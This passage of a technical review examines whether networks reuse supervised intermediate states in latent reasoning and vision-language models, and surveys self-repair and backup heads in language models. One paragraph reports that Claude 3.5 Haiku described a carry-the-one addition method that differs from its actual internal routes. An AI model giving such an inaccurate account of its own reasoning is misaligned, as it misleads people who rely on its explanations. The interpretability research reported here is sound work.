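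CODI formed both intermediate states with three steps, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two remained readable. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much the answer still depends on the early inputs. Suppose the next input is 10. A state of 7 gives 71 and a state of 12 gives 121, both of which equal 21 modulo 50. The multiplication removes the difference between the two states, so the network can get the right result without distinguishing them. If this happens often enough, a network can get most answers right from the last few inputs alone.

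With a prime modulus, multiplying by any nonzero number keeps distinct states distinct, so every earlier input still affects the result. This removes the shortcut, but CODI still did not compute every step. Its accuracy dropped, and its intermediate states became harder to read or disappeared. Removing a shortcut may therefore just make the model fail, unless training also teaches it to carry out the steps.

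### Supervising the steps as text

Shih and colleagues, whose edits to written states changed a model's next step, also compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One was the original model, another was trained on sequences of moves and their final states, and the third was trained on the same sequences but had to write down the state after every move. Each state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves, so the model couldn't work it out just by counting them.

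The researchers gave each version the correct written states up to some point and made the same internal edit to the latest bit. A probe could read that bit perfectly in all three versions, as expected, since the bit was the printed token itself. But only the version trained on running states followed the edit (80% and 91% on the two tasks), while the other two stayed at chance. The pattern was the same in Mistral-7B, with 93% and 94% for the version trained on running states and between 44% and 54% for the others.

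However, the two versions that ignored the edit were not getting the next state by another route. On one task, probes could read the next bit from them only 52 to 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, so they apparently couldn't compute it at all. On the other task, the figure was about 75%. Training on running states taught the model to do the next step, much as the models in the two-step experiments had to learn the second lookup.

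The effect also held when the model wrote its own states. An edit changed the next bit as expected in 66% of cases on the harder task and 90% on the easier one, and the final answer followed the edit in 72% and 85% of cases, respectively. These figures cover only runs where the model had written every state correctly up to the edit, which was 46% of runs on the harder task and 77% on the easier one.

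The supervision here applies to text rather than to a hidden state, which probably makes reuse easier in two ways. First, the model always sees the correct previous state during training, so that state is useful from the first training step. In the two-route model, h supplies nearly all of the answer in this case. Coconut's latent tokens, by contrast, come from the model itself and are unreliable at first. Second, the written state reduces the computation needed, because the model can get the next state from the previous one in a single update, while getting it from the moves alone would take up to six.

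### Feeding correct steps back into the model

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) combines features of written and latent reasoning. The model processes the question in short chunks. After each chunk, a small added network generates a thought in ordinary words, and another compresses it into a set of vectors. The model adds these vectors to its representation of the next chunk at an early layer. During training, the vectors come from the correct thought instead of the one the model generated, so the later layers learn to use an accurate intermediate result from the start, as they do with written running states.

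In one experiment, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters were trained to follow a coin through a series of flips. After training on up to 40 flips, the models with latent reasoning steps were right every time on sequences of 40 to 100. Models trained to write out their reasoning got 64% right, and models trained only on the answer got 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The latent-step models' success on sequences this long suggests that they update the state they receive, because working out the result afresh from up to 100 flips would be much harder.

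On two-step questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 54.9% with this method, about the same as with written reasoning (54.8%). Coconut reached 33.7% and a model trained to answer directly reached 33.5%, so Coconut's latent tokens added almost nothing. On maths problems, this method reached 42.2%, ahead of direct answering (34.1%) and Coconut (32.7%) but well behind written reasoning (60.5%).

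The errors suggest that the answers follow the supervised thoughts. In one problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The question at the end asks how many units are unoccupied on each floor. The model had already started working out totals for the whole building, reached 30 and gave that as its answer instead of 2. When Amos and colleagues also put the question at the beginning, the model calculated the number of occupied units per floor and answered 2. Repeating the question this way in the problems the model had got wrong raised its accuracy across all the maths problems from 42.2% to 48.7%.

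They did not swap thoughts between problems, and the model can still attend to the whole question as it reads, so it could be computing the answer without using the thoughts. Such a swap would be easy because the thoughts are in words. In the building example, one could replace the thought "30" with "45" just before the model answers and see whether the answer changes to 45.

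## Supervised latent tokens in vision-language models

Latent tokens can hold parts of a picture instead of steps of reasoning. In a *vision-language model*, an image encoder divides a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, its *embedding*. A language model takes these vectors and the words of a question as input. Only a few patches matter for a question such as "What colour is the distant cyclist's helmet?" *Latent visual reasoning* trains the model to produce a few latent tokens, often about eight, before it answers. An auxiliary loss pulls these tokens towards the embeddings of the relevant region, which is marked with a box in the training data.

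The supervised variable is therefore a copy of part of the input. Later layers can still access the whole image, so the model can get the answer from the latent tokens or directly from the image. Most of these methods also use *teacher forcing*, in which the model receives the true embeddings at the latent positions during training. After training, the model has no box and must feed back its own latent tokens.

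### Five versions of one auxiliary loss

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the same 438,000 questions. The basic loss was

L = L_answer + 0.1·MSE(h, v)

where h is the hidden state at a latent position, v is the true embedding for that position, and MSE is the average squared difference between their components.

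The baseline used the auxiliary loss throughout training. A second version added noise to the true embeddings the model received during training, and a third dropped the loss after 1,500 of the 2,500 training steps. The two-stage version produced latent tokens first for an enlarged box and then for the box itself. The three-stage version added tokens with no visual target between these two sets.

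The researchers tested them on V\*Bench, which has 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in large pictures. In the table, "match" is the cosine similarity between latent tokens and their targets. The two "change" columns show how many percentage points accuracy changed when the researchers corrupted the latent tokens.

| Version | Match | Accuracy | Change when zeroed | Change when swapped | Probe on answering state | Probe on latent token |
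|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2% | −2.6 | +1.6 | 69.1% | 32.5% |
| Noise | 0.556 | 71.7% | −2.6 | −0.5 | 66.0% | 41.9% |
| Loss dropped | 0.464 | 69.6% | −1.0 | +2.1 | 64.9% | 33.0% |
| Two-stage | 0.777 | 57.1% | 0.0 | +2.1 | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| Three-stage | 0.769 | 57.1% | +2.1 | +2.6 | 48.7% | 34.6% |

Across the five versions, those with a closer match to the targets were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.94, but this comes entirely from the two staged versions, which also had more latent tokens in a different layout. Among the other three, the correlation is about +0.73, and three points don't establish a trend either. The table does show that a model can match its targets much more closely and still answer less accurately.

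The corruption results are stronger evidence. Besides zeroing and swapping, Zhang and colleagues added noise at three strengths. No corruption lowered any version's accuracy by more than 2.6 points, or five questions, and the largest change was a gain of 4.2 points. The strongest noise was about as large as the natural variation in the tokens, so this test avoids the problem with the enormous noise that Cui and colleagues used. But like other tests that measure only accuracy, it can miss changed answers that cancel out.

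The probes predicted the letter of the correct answer with 69.1% accuracy from the baseline's answer-producing state, but only 32.5% from its latent token, below the 37.2% from always guessing A. The latent token therefore held almost no linearly readable information about the letter. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer forms elsewhere, but a model that relied fully on its latent tokens could give the same result. The tokens are supposed to encode what a helmet looks like, and whether "red" is option A or option C depends on the question. Likewise, in the arithmetic network, a probe on h alone couldn't predict h·c when c varies, even under full reuse. The case for a bypass therefore depends on the corruption test.

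### Shared weights or a change of format

If the latent tokens hardly matter, something else must explain why the staged versions scored 13 points below the baseline. Zhang and colleagues propose that the auxiliary loss changes the model through shared weights. The same layers process the image and produce both the latent tokens and the answer, so a gradient that moves h towards v also changes how those layers do everything else. Lippl and Lindsey's theory also allows for this kind of sharing.

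The explanation is plausible, but these five versions can't prove it because none was trained entirely without the auxiliary loss. The version that dropped the loss for the last 1,000 steps answered one fewer question correctly than the baseline, which suggests that supervision during those steps made little difference. A more direct test would use the auxiliary loss to train only a small added component that produces the latent tokens, and block its gradient from the shared layers. If the shared-weights account is right, this version should answer about as well as one with no auxiliary loss, however well its tokens match their targets. Each version would also need several training runs with different random seeds, because Zhang and colleagues used only one.

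Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, ran something close to the missing comparison, using other methods and a 7-billion-parameter model. The original model averaged 63.5% across four benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised this to 65.8%, while fine-tuning with latent tokens gave between 66.5% and 67.8%, depending on the method. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore accounts for more than half of each method's improvement over the original model.

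Guo and colleagues also found a rival explanation for the rest. The special markers that open and close each block of latent tokens may act as a learned signal that changes how the model processes the image. The researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly with its latent tokens and wrongly without them, then kept the two markers and removed everything between them. For two of the three methods, the models still got 78 to 100% of these questions right in most settings. Such a signal is itself stored in the shared weights, so the two explanations overlap, but this one attributes the benefit to the format and not to the visual targets.

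In their swap test, models given another question's latent tokens chose that question's answer 5.3 to 12.7% of the time. This is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, as we would expect if the models ignored the swap. A model that is right 70% of the time picks each of the three wrong options about 10% of the time.

### Published models and perfect hints

*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) found that latent tokens hardly helped. To find out why, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026), tested four published models (LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn). They replaced the latent tokens with zeros, noise or the embedding of a region from an unrelated picture, or removed them. On V\*Bench and BLINK, another set of visual puzzles, every model stayed within two points of its normal accuracy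 under at least one of these changes.

Picking the best of four replacements makes the models look a little more robust than they are. The unrelated regions are the fairest test because they resemble ordinary latent tokens, and they never lowered accuracy by more than four points on these two benchmarks. Some other replacements lowered it far more. Leaving out ILVR's latent tokens cut its V\*Bench accuracy from 63% to 46%, although zeros raised it to 65%. On GQA, a set of multi-step questions, one version of Monet fell from 70% to between 33% and 42% with zeros, noise or nothing, but stayed at 70% with unrelated regions. This model seems to have needed only ordinary-looking tokens in those positions, though a removal test alone would have suggested that it depended on what the tokens held.

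A model might also ignore its latent tokens because they are poor. To test this, Viveiros and colleagues supplied the true embeddings on questions from VisCoT, the main source of training data for three of the four models. Accuracy rose by zero to four points. LVR gained the most, from 73% to 77%, but it scored 78% with no latent tokens.

Their explanation is that the region's embedding contains nothing the model can't easily get from the image. They trained a version of LanteRn with meaningless placeholders, called *pause tokens*, in the latent positions. It scored 79%, the same as a version trained and tested with the true embeddings. The model needs little extra computation to get the region's information without the latent tokens, because the image encoder has already done most of the processing.

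The two-route model of learning predicts the same for pretrained models. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 76.4% on V\*Bench before any of this training, so its existing route leaves little error from which the model could learn to read latent tokens.

### Giving the model a reason to read them

Viveiros and colleagues then changed the training data in two ways. First, they masked the relevant region in the image but still supplied its true embedding as latent tokens. Second, they made puzzles from Tetris-like shapes. Each puzzle shows one shape before and after a rotation, and the model must choose which of four options shows another shape after the same rotation. The latent tokens come from a helper image that demonstrates the rotation. They used 4,000 puzzles for training and 400 for testing.

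| Latent tokens at test time | Full image | Region masked | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| From an unrelated example | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| The model's own | – | – | 33% |
| Pause tokens, in training and testing | 79% | 59% | 34% |

With the full image, all the rows are within two points of each other. With the region masked, the true latent tokens add 14 to 16 points. Masking prevents the model from reading the region directly from the image, so this result doesn't show which route a model would use if both were available. It does show that the model can read latent tokens, and learns to do so when they are the only source of the information it needs.

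The rotated shapes bear more directly on the question of reuse versus parallel computation, because the puzzle contains everything needed for the answer. A model could in principle ignore the latent tokens and compute the rotation from the puzzle. The model with pause tokens had to do this, and after 4,000 examples it reached only 34% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The model with the true latent tokens didn't need to compute the rotation, and it came to depend on those tokens.

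The models relied on the latent tokens when these were the only source or saved substantial work, but not when they duplicated information that was easy to get. This supports the view that networks tend to use the easier route, though a supervised variable isn't easier to use just because it is present. Neither experiment tests the intermediate case, where the model could learn to compute the quantity itself with moderate effort. One could test this by giving the pause-token model enough examples to master rotation, then training a model with latent tokens on the same number and checking whether it still depends on them.

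In the shape experiment, the model scored 86% when it was given latent tokens that had been computed for it. In the example Viveiros and colleagues publish, the label of the helper image gives the second shape and its correct rotation, so the model probably only had to match that result to one of the options. When it had to produce the latent tokens itself, it scored 33%, no better than with pause tokens.

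### The tokens that models produce themselves

On the shape puzzles, the model's own latent tokens were nearly identical from one puzzle to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Viveiros and colleagues call this *collapse*, and they found it in the published models too. On VisCoT, similarities between those models' tokens for different questions ranged from 0.82 to 0.98, while the true tokens for three of the four models had similarities between 0.22 and 0.60. The true tokens for the fourth model, Monet, had a similarity of 0.96, so high similarity alone doesn't prove that information is missing. When Viveiros and colleagues ranked the true tokens for 300 questions by how close each was to the model's own, the right one came first at most 3.3% of the time.

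Teacher forcing gives a model little training in continuing from its own imperfect tokens, so errors can build up. In LVR, the seventh latent token had a similarity of 0.43 to its target when the model had generated the first six itself, and 0.48 when it was given the true ones. But the first token, which has no latent tokens before it, also had a similarity of only 0.48, so accumulated errors explain a small part of the mismatch.

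Collapse can't be the whole reason for the bypass, since models did not use even the true embeddings. The latent tokens in Guo and colleagues' method varied much more between questions, with an average similarity of 0.68, but changing their contents still had little effect. *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in a model that stores written reasoning as compressed visual codes. The reasoning could be recovered from the codes, but accuracy was 53% with them and 51% without.

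Better latent tokens seem to make models rely on them somewhat more. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied visual supervision to the tokens a model generates for itself. Their loss pulls each token towards the relevant region and away from regions of other images, and its gradient flows back through the steps that generated the token. Replacing the eight latent tokens that the answer attended to most lowered the probability of the correct answer by 11 points, compared with 4 points for a model without the new loss. The loss also puts more weight on tokens that the correct answer attends to more than wrong answers do, so the larger drop may partly reflect which tokens the loss emphasises, as well as their better contents.

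Tasks with image outputs may also encourage models to rely on latent tokens. *Oddin* (2026) describes a model that produces blocks of latent tokens before generating an image, and masking those blocks made the image less accurate.

### Removing the other routes

Designers can also force the answer to depend on the latent tokens, as a concept bottleneck does. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) gradually blocks the answer's attention to the image and the question during training, until the answer has to get its information from the latent tokens.

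Closing the other routes from image to answer can reduce accuracy. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, retrained six published methods so that only the latent tokens could carry image information to the answer. None scored above 39.8% on V\*Bench. A version of their own model with no access to the image scored 37.2%, so the six methods' latent tokens carried very little usable information.

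Their own design takes the hidden states of the question's words after the model has combined them with the image, updates them several times while rereading the image, and then discards everything else that carries image information. It reached 81.2% accuracy, slightly above the 79.6% of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Replacing the final state with one from a question with a different answer cut accuracy to 14.0%. Some drop was unavoidable because the model had no other image information, so the notable result is that it stayed accurate under this restriction.

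No auxiliary loss specifies what this state should hold, so it isn't a supervised variable. But the experiment helps locate the route that competes with latent tokens. At an intermediate layer of the original model, the states of the question's words alone gave 75.4% accuracy, compared with 75.9% when the image's states were included. By that layer, the model had already moved nearly everything it needed from the image into the question's states. Latent tokens come after the question, so in an ordinary model they probably duplicate information that the model can already get from those states when it answers.

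Park and colleagues also restored the old route for the original image information after training their model without it. This raised accuracy from 35.6% to 44.5% with noise in the final state, but only from 14.0% to 17.4% after a swap. The later layers could still make some use of the route, but it made up for only a small part of the damage.

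## Redundancy and self-repair in trained language models

Language models trained without supervision on specific intermediate results still contain a lot of redundancy, which people who expect parallel computation cite as evidence. But "redundancy" can mean copied information, several routes active at once, or backups that act only after damage, and these have different consequences for a supervised variable.

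Copied information is the weakest evidence of parallel computation. A later layer may carry a+b only because it copied the value from h. In that case, changing h from 5 to 9 also changes the copy, and the answer becomes 18. A probe that finds a+b in five places may therefore have found one computation and four copies of its result.

Routes that are active at the same time resemble the mixed network, which blends h and g. If pairs of such routes persist through ordinary training, a second computation could also persist alongside a supervised one.

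A backup contributes little or nothing until something disables the main route, as in the earlier example of a network that answers from h but switches to g when h is zero. Backups therefore give more reason to distrust removal tests than to conclude that networks ignore their supervised variables.

### Active routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines the internal computations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin" without writing "Texas".

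To find out how, they trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each word's state separately. This network has 30 million *features*, units that are inactive most of the time and often represent something recognisable, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers traced how strongly the active features affect one another and the answer. They took the attention patterns from the original model and added correction terms for the second network's errors. The resulting graph of influences is only a hypothesis about Claude, so they tested it by changing the same features in Claude.

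The graph for the Dallas question contains both kinds of route. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut also leads to "Austin" without going through Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

This shows that the answer depends on the intermediate state, but not how much the shortcut contributes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the two-step route adds 5 to Austin's score and the shortcut adds 2. After the swap, Sacramento gets 5 and Austin keeps 2, so the model answers "Sacramento" even though the shortcut still works. Austin's lead has fallen by 10, from 7 to −3. Full reuse would have taken it to −7, a fall of 14, so the share of reliance is 10/14, or about 0.71. The researchers also chose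 how strongly to inject the new features, and needed a stronger injection when the replacement wasn't a US state. A strong enough injection could outweigh a large shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues add that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they published successful cases.

Claude also uses two routes to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for "near 36 plus near 60" that promote answers near 92. The other looks up the last digit, using features for "6 plus 9" that promote answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. The researchers tested the last-digit route on a journal citation in which the model gets the year 1995 by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. Replacing the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features changed the year to 1998.

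Neither route can replace the other, because an approximate size doesn't settle the last digit, and a last digit of 5 fits 45 as well as 95. Together they show that a model can produce a sum without first holding the whole sum in one state. If engineers then trained a middle layer to hold the sum, that layer would compete with a method that already works. Asking the model wouldn't reveal the two routes. Claude explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, treat this as a case where the explanation reads well but only tests inside the model can expose what it leaves out.

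Another example from Claude favours reuse. The model completes (4 + 5) * 3, which has the same form as (a+b)·c, with 27. Features for "4 + 5" push towards the answer 9, but when the prompt shows that a multiplication follows, they also drive later features that use the 9 as an intermediate result. Lindsey and colleagues call the graph suggestive. If the graph is right, a language model can learn to compute with an intermediate sum without an auxiliary loss that supervises it.

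### What a removal test leaves out

Self-repair experiments compare two measures of a component's importance. The final score of each possible next word comes from the residual stream, to which every component has added something. A component's *direct effect* is its own addition to the correct word's score, with everything else held fixed. Its *total effect* is the change in that score when researchers replace the component's output, often with its output on unrelated text, and let all later components run again. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

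self-repair = change in score − change in the component's direct effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The difference can have several sources. In this made-up case, the correct word starts with a score of 10, and the experimenter removes a head that supplies 3 of it:

| Contribution to the score | Before | After removal |
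|---|---|---|
| Removed head | 3 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0 | 1.2 |
| Neurons that suppress the word | −1 | −0.4 |
| Everything else | 8 | 8 |
| Sum | 10 | 8.8 |
| Final score, after rescaling raises the sum by 2% | – | 8.98 |

The removal test measures a loss of 1.02 points for a head that normally supplies 3. It would measure the full 3 if the other contributions and the rescaling were held at their original values. Self-repair accounts for the 1.98-point difference, but only 1.2 points of it come from a second source for the answer, the backup head. The rest arises because the suppressing neurons subtract less and rescaling amplifies what is left.

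### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first found such backups in a task where the model has to name a recipient. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, including three *name movers* that copy "Mary" to the output. When they disabled the name movers by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about unrelated people, other heads that normally don't copy the name in this task began to do so.

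Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the correct name's score in this circuit normally exceeds the other name's by 2.57, and that removing all three name movers reduces this margin by only 0.28. Eight known backup heads make up for much of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

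A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks just like an irrelevant head, so Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much more each one's removal mattered once the name movers were gone. A known backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model (50% would be chance). Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, didn't reveal the backups, so they evidently compensate for particular heads and not for damage in general. When the researchers removed the name movers but prevented the heads they had found from changing their outputs, the margin fell sharply, which confirms that these heads account for much of the repair.

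"Backup" may be a misleading name for these heads. According to Rushing and Nanda, some of them copy names in other kinds of text even when the model is intact. They also began copying names in this task when the researchers gave them the earlier state that the name movers read. This could explain how a backup survives weight decay. If its weights help with other text, the loss on that text keeps them in place, and stepping in on this task requires little additional weight.

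### Whole layers and single heads

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They tested it on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. In one example, removing the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. When they removed middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score on average.

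The 70% includes both a larger contribution from later attention layers and a smaller reduction from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer. The balance between these two responses shifted with the depth of the removed layer. When the researchers removed layer 23 of 32, almost all the response came from the MLP layers.

Measured self-repair can be large even when nothing else in the network computes the missing information, because removing a component can also reduce the suppression it triggers later. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a score and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x and the measured self-repair is 0.7x.

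Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters and tested the models on ordinary text instead of one task. Removing many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the correct word's score rose after the removal. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, mostly by suppressing the correct word less. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different prompts involved different neurons. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of words.

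Rushing and Nanda also measured how much of the self-repair is due to normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so rescaling it to a standard length enlarges everything that remains. They estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They advise treating the figure as rough, because it covers only the 2% of words on which each head had the largest direct effect, and they limited the value for each word to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which would be a smaller amount. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and self-repair restores 0.7 of it, 30% of the direct effect is 0.3, but 30% of the self-repair is 0.21.

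Zeroing one attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct word's score, even though there was no later attention or MLP layer that could respond. The increase came entirely from normalisation. In the removal tests on supervised variables, rescaling could likewise partly explain why an answer survives zeroing, especially if the supervised state is large.

### Dormant backups or constant opposition

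*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested how newer Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons in steps from their normal value to the value for the opposite statement, rather than only deleting them, and measured how later components responded.

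Most of the later components responded linearly, whereas a dormant backup that switches on after a loss should stay flat at first and then rise. Of the 81 later components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these worked against the core. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted two held-out settings, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation. The researchers conclude that self-repair releases an opposition that was already there.

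A component of this kind can appear to repair an error without any information about the correct verdict. Suppose the core adds s to the score of the right answer and a later neuron adds −0.3s. With s = 1, the total is 0.7. If an experimenter reverses the core to s = −1, the neuron adds 0.3 to the right answer because it opposes whatever the core supplies.

A straight line doesn't rule out a real backup. A head could contribute 2·(1−λ), where λ is the strength of the main route, so that it adds nothing when the main route is intact and 2 when it is gone. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's names circuit follow a line and oppose the main route. But a head that copies "Mary" must get the name from the sentence, so it can be a second source even if it takes over smoothly. The true/false results also come from a single task, and the researchers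 had selected the components because they promote or suppress words about truth.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked. The figure of around 30% measures a different share, so the two don't conflict. Also, deleting a head usually shortens the state, but moving a neuron to another natural value doesn't necessarily do so.

Other recent measurements suggest that backup and reduced suppression occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from the text. The backup response grew while suppression fell almost to zero. Reduced suppression can compensate only for as much as was being suppressed, so any further compensation would have to come from somewhere else. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backup heads did not trigger the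 backup response, so the backup heads probably respond to changes that reach them through other components. Gong and colleagues also found evidence of backup components outside GPT-2. In eight models from six architecture families, adding the heads their method selected gave a more complete account of the circuit than adding the same number of random heads.

Layers also oppose each other in undamaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if both additions are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. When they changed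 the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Deleting a layer therefore also removes part of the next layer's correction.

In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training, had appeared by 21%, and then strengthened despite weight decay. GPT-2 has backup heads but not this pattern, so the two phenomena are at least partly separate.

### Why training might produce repair

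Wang and colleagues suggested early on that dropout might explain self-repair in GPT-2, since a network trained with dropout does better when other parts can take over from disabled ones. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model that DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, although it could still strengthen backups where developers use it. They conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks components by accident, creating a "natural dropout", but nobody has shown that this happens often enough to matter. By contrast, Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link dropout to the absence of corrections between adjacent layers in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

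*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that further training on the names task increased the self-repair of one name mover head. It suggests dropout and a stronger overall circuit as possible causes, but didn't test either. The increase need not mean that the backups became more effective. If the head's direct effect doubled from 1 to 2 and the model still recovered 70% of it, self-repair would rise from 0.7 to 1.4.

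A different explanation is the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads may be able to copy a name, and the earliest one to act removes the signal that triggers copying. If an experimenter disables that head, the signal remains and triggers a later head. Rushing and Nanda found supporting evidence when they added heads' own output to their input, which made some heads contribute less. But they note that some basic types of head don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis can't describe everything a transformer does.

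This account predicts that the network reuses a supervised variable in normal operation. If h already supplies a+b, a later component that could compute the sum has no error left to correct, so it would compute the sum only when h is missing.

Suppression may have a separate purpose. Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the score of the correct name, and speculated that they help the model hedge. Suppose a model chooses between two names and is right 80% of the time. A score difference of 3 gives its choice a probability of 95% and an average cross-entropy loss of about 0.65. A difference of 1.39 lowers the probability to 80% and the loss to 0.50. This explains why a model should avoid overconfidence, but not why it needs separate heads to do so, since the name movers could raise the correct name's score by less.

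Training could favour two active routes because averaging their outputs reduces noise, as the earlier calculation showed. This can't explain a dormant backup, because a head that contributes nothing can't help average out noise. The argument also requires the errors in the two routes to be independent, which none of the experiments above tested.

### Redundancy beside a supervised state

The models in these experiments learned mainly from text, and no auxiliary loss trained a particular hidden state to encode a particular intermediate result. The findings therefore show that redundancy survives ordinary training, but not that a second computation would arise beside a supervised variable. GPT-2's backup heads are useful on other text, whereas a second copy of a+b in a small arithmetic network might have no use. The risk of a parallel computation is greater in a pretrained language model, as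 the two-route model of learning suggested.

These studies' measure of self-repair also doesn't transfer directly to an intermediate result. A name mover adds directly to the score of the word "Mary". The sum a+b helps only after a later layer has multiplied it by c, so its direct effect on the answer may be zero even if the network fully reuses it. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their work covers only direct effects, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether networks also repair internal features.

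A swap test can separate a backup from ordinary parallel computation if the experimenter runs it twice. Suppose a network computes y = (h + k)·c, where k is a later correction that is normally 0 but becomes g − h when an experimenter changes h. Here g is a second copy of h's original value. With c = 2, swapping h from 5 to 9 makes k equal to −4, so the answer stays at 10. Holding k at 0 during the same swap gives 18, which shows that h normally supplies the value. A parallel network that computes y = g·c gives 10 both times.

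In a language model, the experimenter would first have to find k. Gong and colleagues' method could help by ranking later components according to how much more their removal matters once the supervised state is gone. Repeating the search on the model before it is trained with the auxiliary loss would show which of those components were already there.
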